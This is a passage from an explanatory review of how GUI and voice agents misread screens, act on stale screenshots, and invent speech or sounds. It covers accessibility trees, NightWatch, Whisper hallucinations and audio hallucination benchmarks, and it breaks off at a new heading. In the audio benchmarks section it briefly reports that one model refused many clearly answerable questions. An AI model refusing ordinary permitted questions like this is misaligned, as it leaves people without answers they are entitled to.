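Zhang, He and colleagues found this kind of drawback when they tested three existing methods that search, zoom into or parse parts of the screen. The methods barely changed how often four open models chose the right type of action, but they lowered the rate of fully correct actions in all 12 combinations of method and model, with an average relative drop of 28%. The researchers attribute this to the narrower view, which makes it easier to choose an action but removes the context needed to decide where on the screen to perform it. Even without these methods, the models got only 9 to 14% of actions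 fully right, and some of the tasks depended on sound, which cropping can't supply. The result is evidence against cropping by default, but it doesn't rule out crops that an agent requests for a good reason.

Wang and colleagues tested another possible remedy, training on varied screens, by giving UI-TARS-1.5 up to 25,000 altered examples. Its accuracy on unaltered pages fell from 63.3% to 61.4%, and zooming out still reduced its accuracy by about as much as before the training. They adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, so fuller training might still work.

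### Giving the agent text as well as pixels

An accessibility tree can remove some sources of misreading. It lists each element with its role, name and state, so the agent can read the word "checked" instead of having to detect a faint tick, and can select a button by its entry in the list instead of estimating its coordinates.

That depends on the developer having filled in the names. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) checked AndroidControl, a large collection of phone screens that developers use to train and test agents. About 43% of the elements that need a description because they show no text of their own, such as icons, had none. The figure was 73% for input controls, including text fields, checkboxes and switches, or 69% if hint text counts as a name. An agent that reads only the tree might learn that a box is checked but not what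 it is for.

Some of those elements are probably decorative and don't need a name, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. But among tappable graphics without text, the ones that people used in the recorded tasks had descriptions 9 percentage points more often than the others on the same screens. An agent's score on such tasks may therefore overstate how well it would do in the rest of the app.

Adding the screenshot back fills many of these gaps. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes an existing tool that returns the tree and a screenshot together by default, and a newer design that marks missing information and lets the model request a screenshot when the tree isn't enough. The newer design avoids processing a picture at every step, but it only works if the model detects that it needs one, and the furniture test showed that models often fail to do this.

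### Replacing the screen altogether

Xie and Chen (2026), in *ASIL*, go further and replace the screenshot with a structured description of the software's state, taken from its files, scripts or programming interface. Instead of clicking, the agent issues commands, such as changing the value of a spreadsheet cell. On 380 tasks in 15 applications, GPT-5.4 succeeded 81.6% of the time with this system and 6.6% with screenshots and clicks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 81.2% and 26.6%.

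The gap is very large, but it doesn't measure misreading, because the structured version changed what the agent could do as well as what it could see. One command can replace a long series of clicks. In one LibreOffice task, the screenshot agent used up its steps repeating a paste command, which may have had nothing to do with misreading the screen. The structured agents also received hints about what would count as success. On 30 tasks, removing the hints lowered GPT-5.4's successes from 29 to 26, so they explain only a small part of the difference. The comparison did not include an agent that sees structured state but has to click, or one that sees only screenshots but can issue commands.

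The format of the text matters too. On 60 LibreOffice tasks, agents using ASIL scored 28 to 38 points higher than agents using the program's own automation interface, even though that interface exposes all of its automation functions. Structured state isn't available for software with no readable files, scripting or programming interface, and people still have to review how each new application connects to the system.

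### When the text is wrong

A wrong name is harder for an agent to notice than a missing one, which at least gives it a reason to look at the picture. If a developer copies a "Save" button to make a "Delete" button and forgets to change its hidden description, the tree will contain two buttons called "Save". A sighted user wouldn't notice, because the label on the screen is right.

Errors can also come from the software between the screen and the model. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it examined to tools supplying evidence that didn't exist, was out of date or didn't belong to the live target. One agent's tool reported a screen of 1920×1080 pixels whatever the real size. This can misplace clicks in the same way as converting coordinates from the wrong screenshot size.

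None of these studies measured what agents do when the tree and the screenshot disagree. The experiments on conflicting captions and photographs give some reason for concern, because text that stated its answer outright usually had more influence than the picture. A direct test would show the agent the same screenshot twice, once with a correct tree and once with one false name in the tree. An agent that compares the two sources should notice the conflict and check before it clicks. If it presses a button marked "Delete" on the screen because the tree lists it as "Save", the added text has caused the error.

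## What happens when the screen changes while the agent is thinking?

An agent can read a screen correctly and still do the wrong thing if the screen changes before its action arrives. In one colour-matching game, an agent had to click a cyan square among several squares that kept changing places. It chose the right square but took 5.8 seconds to click, and by then an orange square was in that position. The courier assistant makes a similar mistake if it places the order before the customer says "sorry, fifteen".

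Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, describe the game and give a formal definition of a stale action. Let v(a, s) be 1 if action a is valid on screen s and 0 if it isn't. The agent chooses a from a screenshot o and sends it at time t, when the screen is s(t). The action is stale if

v(a, o) > v(a, s(t)).

Since v is always 0 or 1, this is true only when the action was valid on the screen the agent saw and is invalid on the screen where it lands, so a click that was wrong from the start doesn't count as stale.

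A screen can change a lot between when the agent looks at it and when it acts. Su and colleagues cite earlier measurements of this delay, which averaged 6.51 seconds on OSWorld, the set of live desktop tasks, and ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds on Android phones.

### Four events and four ways to fail

The length of the delay doesn't show what went wrong. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) divides each step into four events: something relevant changes on the screen (E), the agent receives an observation (O), the agent commits to a decision it can no longer revise (D), and the application receives the action (A).

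Suppose an agent has to copy a four-digit code into a form. It takes screenshots at 0 and 200 milliseconds, commits to an action at 300, and the form receives the code at 400. Four different failures can occur in those 400 milliseconds.

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Missed | At 50 ms, a notice tells the user to enter a backup code instead. It vanishes at 150 ms, so neither screenshot shows it. |
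| Stale | The code changes at 100 ms and the second screenshot shows the new one, but the agent still commits to the old one. |
| Invalidated | The code changes at 350 ms, after the agent has committed and before the form receives its entry. |
| Late | The code stays the same, but the form closes at 380 ms. |

Each failure needs a different remedy. In the first case, more frequent screenshots would catch the notice. In the second, the agent already has the new code and needs a way to use it. Faster delivery would help in the third case, and a faster overall response would help in the fourth.

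Chen and Wang use "stale" more narrowly than the definition above, only for actions where newer evidence reached the agent before it committed. Their categories can also overlap. In two runs they describe, an agent clicked a notification 400 milliseconds after observing it, and the click failed because the notification had disappeared. In the first run, the notification disappeared after the agent committed to the click. In the second, it disappeared before the agent committed, but the latest screenshot still showed it. Chen and Wang class the first click as invalidated and the second as missed, although both were also late.

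### Paused, replayed and live

Chen and Wang ran the same tasks under three conditions to separate timing from other causes of failure. In Paused, the task pauses while the agent thinks. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots that a running program would produce, but an action that was right at the start still counts as correct. In Live, the task keeps running, and the action must be right when the application receives it.

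One agent, which used separate models to plan and to find click positions, succeeded in 96% of Replay trials and 29% of Live trials. It received the same screenshots at the same times in both, so the changing screenshots alone can't explain the drop.

Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, had to click a notification within 4 seconds. It succeeded every time in Paused and Replay but failed every time in Live because it took 5.3 seconds. On two other tasks, clicking a moving balloon and following a trading signal that reversed after 2 seconds, its success rate also fell from 100% to 0%, even though it responded before the deadline.

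These figures don't measure how often timing causes failures in ordinary software. Chen and Wang built five small tasks and chose speeds and deadlines that would expose the problem. They also ran the timing tests only on agents that had already passed the paused version, which partly explains the high paused scores.

### Correcting a click without thinking again

On the balloon task, the researchers kept the model call and the times of commitment and receipt the same, and changed only which screenshot supplied the click position. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels a second, using the latest screenshot instead of the first raised the hit rate from 0% to 100%, even though the agent responded no faster.

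They then compared this correction with the more obvious remedy of running the model again when the screen changes. The table gives successes out of 100 trials for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Change on the screen | Keep the original action | Run the model again | Update the pending action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel a second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
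| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again worked when the screen changed once and then stayed still. If the balloon kept moving, the new click was also out of date. At 2 pixels a second, a second attempt turned success into failure, which is a little surprising because it started from a newer screenshot. The second attempt may have taken slightly longer than the first, letting the balloon drift just far enough for the click to miss.

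Updating the click took about a thousandth of a second, while another model call added as much as 6.1 seconds. But the updating routines were specific to each task. To update a click on the balloon, a routine needs a record that the balloon was the target and a way to find it in a new picture, which is harder on an unfamiliar website. An agent that selects a button by its entry in the accessibility tree may get some of the same benefit if the software looks up the button's position when it clicks. Neither method helps when the trading signal reverses, because the agent then has to make a different decision.

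### Preparing an answer in advance

If an agent's action is right but late, the agent can try to think earlier. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a prompt that appeared briefly and asked for one of three keys. While the screen was quiet, the model wrote out what to do for each possible prompt. When the prompt appeared, it only had to pick the matching entry, which took much less text than writing an answer from scratch.

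With 650 milliseconds to respond, the ordinary agent succeeded in 21 of 42 trials and the prepared one in 33. A difference that large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand repetitions (p = 0.0018). Predicting the event was not enough alone, since a version that predicted two steps ahead but still wrote out its answer after the prompt appeared never succeeded.

The prepared agent did not keep this advantage on a broader set of 39 web tasks with deadlines, where it solved 6 and the ordinary agent solved 7. The four tasks that only the prepared agent solved were on dashboards where it could list the possible responses beforehand. The five that only the ordinary agent solved required several steps in order, or depended on values and positions that the agent could not know in advance.

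A simpler remedy is to make the model write less. Chen and Wang's controller, Chronotope, cut the response time of the 27-billion-parameter model by 85.5% compared with Agent S3, an existing system that writes out checks and plans at every step. Shorter output accounted for most of the reduction. With 8 seconds to respond, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. These tasks need little planning, though, so they don't show what an agent would lose by writing less on harder tasks.

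### Seeing what happens between screenshots

None of this helps with an event the agent never saw. In *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, Li and Shi (2026) point out that a typical agent takes one screenshot every 3 to 5 seconds and hears nothing. They built DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks that depend on changing pictures or sound. One task is to count the reviews on a rotating display that mention "excellent". The display shows one of five reviews at a time, so no single screenshot contains the answer.

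Their system saves extra frames between steps, transcribes speech, and has the model write a short note about what it sees. The note stays in the model's history after the images are gone. With this system, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 38% to 82%. Two later runs gave 78% and 76%, so the first result was somewhat lucky.

Some of the gain came from the new prompt format, which included a list of the page's elements. A version with this format but no extra frames, sound or notes reached 57%, and adding only the frames raised that to 58%. The extra frames became useful mainly once the model described them in writing. They hurt Gemini 3 Flash, whose score rose from 45% to 57% when they were removed. Performance on games fell across models because the additional processing slowed each step.

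### A small model that keeps watch

NightWatch, a system by Su and colleagues, leaves the agent unchanged and adds a much smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to watch the screen. The smaller model receives frames from a ten-frame-per-second stream and answers fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the element the agent is about to click is still there. NightWatch applies simple rules to the answers and can interrupt the agent's reasoning, cancel a pending action, or wake the agent to take its next screenshot. In the colour-matching game, it cancelled the click that would have landed on orange.

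Waking the agent at the right time also keeps it from looking too soon. Most agents pause for a fixed time after each action, ranging from 0 to 10 seconds in OSWorld's official agent scripts. In the OSWorld runs, half of the screens settled within 1.22 seconds, but one in a hundred took more than about 16 seconds. An agent that pauses only briefly may capture a half-loaded page, but waiting long enough for the slowest screens wastes time on almost every step.

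The researchers tested two agents on 100 OSWorld tasks and on the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that don't need sound, running each task three times. MiMo-V2.6-Flash is the larger model. The ± figures are standard deviations across the three runs.

| Agent and tasks | Fixed pauses | With NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, OSWorld | 66.3% ± 4.5 | 68.0% ± 3.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, dynamic web | 39.5% ± 4.2 | 44.2% ± 5.1 |
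| Qwen3.8-27B, OSWorld | 56.3% ± 2.1 | 58.7% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, dynamic web | 34.7% ± 5.4 | 34.7% ± 4.1 |

All the differences in success could be due to chance. With MiMo, NightWatch had 5 more successes in 300 OSWorld runs and 7 more in 147 web runs. The web gain is 4.7 points, only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3.8, which is estimated from the spread between runs. The researchers also rebuilt the fixed-pause agent inside their own controller, with the same 2-second pause, and it scored 33.3% instead of 39.5%. That 6.2-point drop is larger than NightWatch's gain, but measured against the rebuilt agent, NightWatch's gain would be 10.9 points. The true gain could be nothing or considerably more than 4.7 points.

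The time saved on OSWorld is better established. Time spent outside the model's reasoning fell from 197 to 133 seconds per task for MiMo (p = 0.026) and from 190 to 112 seconds for Qwen (p = 0.016). But reasoning takes up most of an agent's time, so total time fell by only 8% for MiMo and 11% for Qwen.

Su and colleagues report that on ordinary desktop tasks in OSWorld, NightWatch cut stale actions from 17.4% to 8.3% of MiMo's steps. They counted an action as stale if anything significant changed anywhere on the screen between the screenshot and the action. When they counted only changes around the target, the figures were 1.2% and 0.8%. NightWatch cancelled just 3 actions per 100 OSWorld tasks, so nearly all of its benefit there came from shorter waits. Even at 1.2%, a task with 20 clicks would have a 21% chance of at least one changed target if the risk were independent for each click,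 though not every change makes a click wrong.

Cancellation matters more on the dynamic web tasks. Without it, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. But NightWatch can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent can answer. On 21 of the 49 tasks, MiMo failed every time with or without the watcher. It reasoned for an average of 9.1 seconds per step on those tasks, and most of the NightWatch runs ended at the time limit.

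### Deciding how long to watch

On a short-video app, an agent also has to decide which clips are worth watching. *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a replica of such an app, with 499 tasks and 1,528 videos. While the videos play, the agent can take a screenshot or record the screen for as long as it chooses. In some tasks it has to compare clips, and in others it has to find and report a video that breaks a rule.

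People succeeded on 94.0% of the tasks, and the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded on 69.3%. People also watched slightly less of the total video time, 9.7% compared with the model's 11.9%. They tended to glance first, and for 52% of the videos they watched no more than a tenth. None of the four strongest models did this for more than 26% of the videos.

The researchers examined 100 runs from each of those four models. Depending on the model, the agent watched too little of a video it needed in 39 to 61% of runs, and too much of one it didn't need in 25 to 43%. Some runs had both problems. These rates don't measure how many wrong answers came from watching too little.

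Telling Seed 1.8 to watch differently didn't help. It scored 65.6% with its normal instructions, 56.3% when told to watch less, 57.1% when told to watch more, and 59.4% when told to glance first and then watch the relevant videos, as people do. The researchers conclude that the model lacks the skill and not just the instruction, but they tried this on only one model. All the videos and instructions were in Chinese, and the replica has no live recommendation system, so the figures may differ on other platforms.

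### Why a paused test can't show these failures

If a test stops the screen while the agent thinks, the agent acts on the same screen it saw. In the formula for a stale action, s(t) equals o, so v(a, o) can't be greater than v(a, s(t)). During the pause, messages can't appear and vanish, codes can't expire, and deadlines can't pass. An agent may still fail such a test by misreading the screen or choosing badly, but not by acting on an out-of-date reading.

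Using real, running software doesn't solve this by itself. Chen and Wang compared existing tests and found that OSWorld and WebArena, a set of web tasks, let time pass while the agent thinks but don't check whether a late action still works. A slow agent isn't penalized if nothing relevant changes while it thinks. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) extends OSWorld's setup with events that happen between screenshots, so an agent can miss something it needs, but Chen and Wang say it doesn't test whether the action arrives in time.

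A paused test also gives a model the same score whether it answers in half a second or in a minute. A developer who picks the highest-scoring model could therefore choose one that is too slow for the job.

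## What do models hear when the sound is unclear?

A speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper writes a transcript one token at a time. For each position it estimates

P(yₜ | y<ₜ, a),

the probability of a token yₜ given the text so far, y<ₜ, and the audio, a. Clear audio mostly settles what comes next. When the audio is unclear, the text so far has more influence, and the model tends to continue with whatever usually follows such words. It learned those patterns from transcripts of real speech, so its guesses read like something a person might have said.

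The mildest error is swapping similar words, such as "fifty" for "fifteen". Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected stranger errors in *Back to Basics*. A distorted "ah yeah" became "I'm with breast", and a recording that stopped after "who identified" became "I don't know if I can." One recogniser, given only "so Putin took the", completed the sentence and added a claim about what Putin had decided about the West.

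Speech recognisers often produce text when nobody is speaking. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech, and it produced text for 40.3% of them (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, 2025). According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the text was often a repeated acknowledgement, an applause marker or a phrase in the style of subtitles.

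Models invent text much less often when clips are cut closely around speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes an automatic search for two obvious signs of invented text: long runs of repeated tokens, and words transcribed where a voice detector finds no speech. The search found these signs in 33 of 8,000 podcast and YouTube clips (0.41%) and in 1 of 8,000 clips of carefully selected read speech. It can't detect fluent invented text in the middle of a real sentence, so the true rates are presumably higher.

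### One wrong number, five missing fillers

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words the speaker actually said. Suppose a customer says "um so yeah hi uh please send a package to fifteen Oak Street", which is 13 words.

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Where the package goes |
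|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the five filler words | 5 missing | 5/13 = 38% | 15 Oak Street |
| Writes "fifty" for "fifteen" | 1 wrong | 1/13 = 8% | 50 Oak Street |

The transcript with the higher error rate is the useful one, because the formula gives every word the same weight.

Added words can push the word error rate above 100%. In one of Tay and colleagues' examples, the speaker says "Yeah" and the recogniser writes a 16-word apology for being unable to listen to audio files. That counts as one wrong word and 15 added ones against one spoken word, a rate of 1,600%, so a handful of such replies can distort an average. If nobody spoke, there are no spoken words to divide by and the rate is undefined. Studies of silence therefore count how often the recogniser writes anything.

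### "Careless Whisper" and hospital notes

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues drew attention to invented speech with *Careless Whisper* (2024). In April and May 2023, they ran Whisper on 13,140 segments from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that can make speech halting. Healthcare Brew (2024), a trade publication, reports that each segment lasted ten seconds and that Whisper invented text in 187 of them (1.4%).

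Koenecke and colleagues judged nearly 40% of the inventions harmful or concerning. Some added violence to what the speaker had said, some made up facts about people, and some implied a false authority. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Whisper invented more when speakers left longer pauses, as people with speech impairments often do. This fits the results on silence, since a long pause contains no words.

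News reports in 2024 said that hospitals were using transcription tools built on Whisper. Healthcare Brew describes the risk that invented text could misrepresent patients with irregular speech and put errors in their assessment records. A doctor who reads the note later may not notice an invented sentence, because it is as fluent as the real ones and checking it requires the original recording.

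A 15-minute consultation contains 90 ten-second segments, so if each had an independent 1.4% chance of containing invented text, about 72% of consultations would have at least one such segment. The real figure could be much lower, because clinic recordings differ from AphasiaBank and hospital tools may filter their transcripts. The study also tested the Whisper service of early 2023, so it is poor evidence about current recognisers.

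### Do newer recognisers still invent speech?

*CrisperWhisper* (2024), one attempt at a fix, is a retrained Whisper that also gives accurate timestamps for each word. It produced no harmful inventions on the AphasiaBank recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, but it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. The developers removed these loops by deleting any word shorter than 50 milliseconds. If the test included only recordings on which the original Whisper had failed, it couldn't detect new inventions on other recordings.

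CrisperWhisper still invents speech. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested it and six other recognisers on company earnings calls, using 3,611 clips selected because the recognisers disagreed strongly on them. People marked every word or phrase in the transcripts that didn't correspond to any sound in the recording. CrisperWhisper invented something in 21.4% of the clips, the lowest rate of the seven. Whisper large-v2, the model it was made from, had the highest rate, 43.8%. These clips were unusually hard, so the figures don't show how often the recognisers invent speech in ordinary use.

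Most of the inventions were short. On average, each model's ten most common invented phrases, such as "thank you" and "okay", made up 55% of its inventions. But GPT-4o mini, which the researchers used to rate severity, classed more than a quarter of the inventions as severe even for the models that mostly added harmless words. Word error rate was a weak indicator of which transcripts contained inventions. Some that did had a rate of only 6.25%, or one error in 16 words.

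Tay and colleagues tested seven recognisers on *WildASR*, a set of real recordings in four languages. They altered some recordings in controlled ways without changing the words. They simulated clipping, which happens when someone speaks too loudly for the microphone, by flattening the loudest 40% of the signal's range. They created noise gaps by inserting three or five bursts of noise between pieces of speech, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds. The table gives average word error rates for English.

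| Recording | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Room echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Noise gaps | 6.7% | 87.6% |

Nova 2 accounts for most of the increase in errors that clipping caused on read speech. Its error rate rose from 6.0% to 60.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.6% to 7.9%. Without Nova 2, the average error rate on clipped recordings would be about 8%.

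The noise gaps are more worrying because they barely affect the recognition of read speech but severely disrupt the recognition of conversation. In Japanese and Korean conversations, where the researchers counted characters instead of words, the error rate reached about 140%. Wrong and missing characters can't add up to more than 100%, so the recognisers must have added a lot of text that nobody said.

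A recording that stops too early is a different problem from clipping, although people sometimes call both "clipped". To test it, the researchers cut recordings in the middle of a word or sentence and treated the words before the cut as the correct transcript. They also measured the hallucination error rate, which is meant to capture changes of meaning. It ranged from 6.1% to 12.4% on the cut English recordings and from 20.5% to 38.5% on complete utterances of fewer than six words.

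Word error rate and hallucination rate rank the recognisers differently. On short English utterances, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest word error rate, 73.9%, but a hallucination rate of 27.3%. Scribe V1 had a lower word error rate, 57.2%, and the highest hallucination rate, 38.5%.

People who listened to a sample of WildASR made errors on only 4.7% of the words, so most of the speech was intelligible. Tests with artificial voices can miss errors that models make on real speech. Whisper's error rate was 21.7% on recordings of real English-speaking children, but 3.7% when a speech generator read the same words.

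### What about sounds other than speech?

An audio-language model may also have to say whether a dog barked, which of two sounds came first, or what instrument is playing. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluAudio* with 5,720 questions about speech, everyday sounds and music. They built the questions from templates, such as "Does the recording contain a '[LABEL]' sound?", and had people check the answers. They designed 57.4% of the questions to provoke false claims, for instance by naming a sound that wasn't in the clip.

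No model did well throughout. MiMo-Audio had the best average on speech (52.8%) and music (75.8%), while Qwen2.5-Omni scored slightly higher on everyday sounds (84.7%).

Some high scores on individual tasks came from a tendency to answer yes. Kimi-Audio got 93.6% right when asked about the presence of a sound, but only 6.4% when the question named a sound picked at random. If the correct answer was always "yes" in the first set and "no" in the second, Kimi-Audio answered yes about 94% of the time in both, so its answers gave no information about whether the sound was there.

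Some low scores came from refusals instead. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer many questions that had clear answers. It averaged 16.6% on speech, and got only 9.8% right when asked whether two voices overlapped, a yes-or-no question on which guessing should get about half right. We can learn little about hearing from many of the music scores, which are exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. This pattern suggests that some models gave the same answer to every question of a given type.

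*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) lets models answer in their own words. It has 12,000 questions, four for each of 3,000 clips, all written to mislead the model. Half test for context hallucination, a claim that the audio doesn't support. One asks how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. The other half test for knowledge hallucination, a false or unsupported claim about a topic related to the audio. One asks what the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas", a source that doesn't exist, says about a drum. A model can pass by correcting the question or saying it can't determine the answer.

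The hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain an unsupported claim. These are five of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Claims about the audio | Claims about the world | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48.2% | 23.9% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 48.6% | 24.4% | 36.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 55.5% | 39.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.2% | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| MiMo-Audio | 78.5% | 71.1% | 74.8% |

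The first two models have almost the same score but behave differently. On questions about speech and everyday sounds that required outside knowledge, Qwen2.5-Omni declined to answer about three quarters of the time. It invented who had recorded a clip or with what equipment in only 1.4% of cases, compared with 34.2% for Gemini. But it accepted false statements about the world 54.6% of the time, compared with 25.8% for Gemini.

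Gemini's 36.5% also combines very different kinds of sound. For claims about the audio itself, its rate was 73.6% on music, 62.6% on everyday sounds and 9.5% on speech. The speech figure is the most relevant to a voice agent, but it too comes from questions designed to mislead.

### Mishearing a sound or inventing one

Barański and colleagues count a word in a transcript as invented only if it has "no phonetic correspondence" with the recording, so "fifty" for "fifteen" is a mishearing. Some cases are still hard to classify. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) gives an example from WildASR in which the speaker talks about birds that look like a dinosaur, and the recogniser writes "about her that look like a". A language model judged this to be a hallucination. But "her" shares a vowel with "birds", and most of the other transcribed words match the recording, though some spoken words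 are missing, so a person could reasonably call it a bad mishearing.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish hallucination from a general lack of ability, but their accuracy score combines the two. A model that can't tell which of two notes is louder and picks the wrong one loses the same mark as a model that reports a violin in a silent clip. The researchers also class needless refusals as a form of hallucination, although a model that refuses hasn't claimed anything about the sound.

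Soi and colleagues instead check each claim for support, which handles refusals and partial answers better. For questions about the world, they also tell their judge to excuse mishearing the clip. But the problem remains for questions about the audio. A model that counts drum hits in a guitar recording may have mistaken the guitar for a drum, or it may have recognised the guitar and gone along with the question anyway.

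Gemini's results suggest that poor hearing is a large part of the problem. Gemini usually rejected false assumptions about speech, which it should not have done if it simply accepted whatever a question assumed. It seems to have more trouble when the evidence against the assumption is a non-speech sound. Asking a neutral question about the same clip, such as which instruments are playing, would test this. If the model named the guitar, it must have heard it.

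### Can a judge that doesn't hear the clip be trusted?

People can't check every claim in tens of thousands of responses, so Soi and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, as the judge. It reads the question, the response, a written description of the clip and a rule for what counts as unsupported. For questions about the world, it can also search the web. Its verdicts matched human verdicts 90.1% of the time, while two people agreed with each other about 94% of the time.

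The 90.1% agreement between the judge and people may be slightly too high. The researchers revised the judge's rules after studying where it disagreed with people on 1,000 responses, took its worked examples from the same set, and appear to have measured agreement on that set too. The judge also works from a description without the audio, so if a model mentions a real cough that the description leaves out, the judge may count it as invented. With about one verdict in ten in dispute, the 0.4-point gap between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni is too small to show a real difference.

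The judge is still a clear improvement on scoring by correctness alone. People who reviewed 1,000 responses to HalluAudio's questions found much less hallucination than the benchmark's own scoring method reported, and the new judge's rate was close to theirs. The same was true of AHa-Bench, an older benchmark.

Language models did much worse at finding invented words in transcripts, even when given the correct transcript. In HALAS, half of the transcripts that Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged contained no invented words, and it missed 64% of the transcripts that did contain them. It was right 84.5% of the time, but inventions were so rare in that test that a detector that never flagged anything would have done just as well. GPT-4o mini caught more inventions, but 70% of the transcripts it flagged had none. Both are older, cheaper models, and neither had the detailed rules that helped the judge in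 MISHAP-Bench, so a current model with more detailed instructions might do better.

### Do the remedies work?

Soi and colleagues tested four methods that change how a model picks its next word, without retraining it. Each computes the model's scores for the possible next tokens twice, once normally (z) and once under a condition that should make the answer worse (z⁻), and combines them as

γz − δz⁻,

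where γ and δ are fixed weights. In audio-aware decoding, the second run leaves out the audio, with γ = 2 and δ = 1. Suppose someone asks how many times the cat meows, and with the doorbell recording "two" scores 3 and "none" scores 2.5. Without the recording, "two" still scores 3, because the question suggests it, and "none" scores 1. The combined scores are 2×3 − 3 = 3 for "two" and 2×2.5 − 1 = 4 for "none", so the model now gives the right answer.

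The averages here come from the results for the eight models on which the researchers could run all four methods.

| Second set of scores comes from | Average hallucination rate | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 59.5% | – |
| The question without the audio | 48.6% | 8 of 8 |
| The audio with noise added | 58.2% | 5 of 8 |
| An added instruction to ignore the audio, used only when the model is unsure | 61.2% | 1 of 8 |
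| An earlier layer of the model | 58.9% | 4 of 8 |

Only audio-aware decoding helped much, and its benefit ranged from 18.8 points for MiMo-Audio to 0.2 for Qwen2.5-Omni. For Qwen2.5-Omni's claims about everyday sounds, the rate worsened from 50.6% to 64.4%. The method also adds a sentence telling the model to focus on the audio, which may account for some of the improvement. The researchers couldn't test it on Gemini because the interface they used didn't provide the token scores the method needs.

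A developer can look for signs of invented text in a speech recogniser's internal activations. Barański and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Whisper large-v3. It found 58.5% of the transcripts that contained invented text, but 46% of the transcripts it flagged had none. The classifier could help decide which passages a person should check against the recording, but it's too unreliable for deleting text automatically.

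## How do hearing errors become wrong actions?

A voice agent acts through tool calls, which are commands to other software, such as an order for a delivery to 50 Oak Street. Ivry and colleagues group the ways unclear sound leads to a wrong tool call by what the agent misjudges: what someone said, who said it, or whether they had finished. An agent that gets every word right can still misjudge who spoke or whether they had finished.

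### What did the caller say?

The context of an ordinary sentence helps a listener correct a misheard word, but an email address has few such clues, and one wrong letter makes it useless. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tests in isolation whether an agent can get exact details from a caller, using 200 short tasks. In each, the agent asks a simulated caller for one missing value, such as a name, a date or a medication, and enters it in a database, where it must match the correct value exactly. The caller spells accurately when asked and corrects the agent if it reads back the wrong value.

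A text version of the agent passed all 200 tasks. The voice versions used recent models from OpenAI (gpt-realtime-2, at two reasoning settings), Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) and xAI (Grok Voice Think Fast), and passed 14 to 41% of tasks. To pass a task, a voice version had to succeed in an ordinary call, a noisy call and a call with interruptions.

Inconsistency explains much of that shortfall. With detailed instructions about checking what it heard, gpt-realtime-2 passed about 76% of tasks in each of three ordinary runs, but it passed only 51.5% of tasks in all three. When noisy and interrupted calls replaced two of the ordinary runs, it passed 38.5% in all three.

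Under the strict standard, the agents succeeded on 60% of dates and 47% of phone numbers, but on only 8% of email addresses and 2% of medications. Dates and phone numbers have fixed formats that rule out many mishearings. Medication names come from a fixed list, but the agents didn't have access to it. A pharmacy's agent that could check the pharmacy's list would presumably do better.

### Who said it?

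Someone asks a voice assistant, "Should we order the new pasta?", and a companion says no, they should get the usual. An assistant that mistakes the two speakers for one will interpret the reply as the user changing their mind. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that people differ on whether an assistant should follow the companion's suggestion, but the assistant has to detect that two people are speaking before it can apply either preference.

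The researchers built two sets of 2,000 recordings with synthetic voices. In one, a second person interrupts the user. In the other, a single voice speaks both parts of exchanges that could plausibly come from one person. Some recordings form matched pairs with identical words, so a listener can tell how many people are speaking only from the voices. They kept only recordings that Whisper transcribed perfectly, so misheard words are unlikely to explain the failures.

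Existing models often treated the two speakers as one. A model trained on interruptions learned to handle them, but it relied on the wording, so it also tended to detect an interruption when a single speaker said the same words. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by adding single-voice versions of the same sentences to the training data. Ma and Lin's mixed video clips similarly made an easy clue useless.

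### Had the speaker finished?

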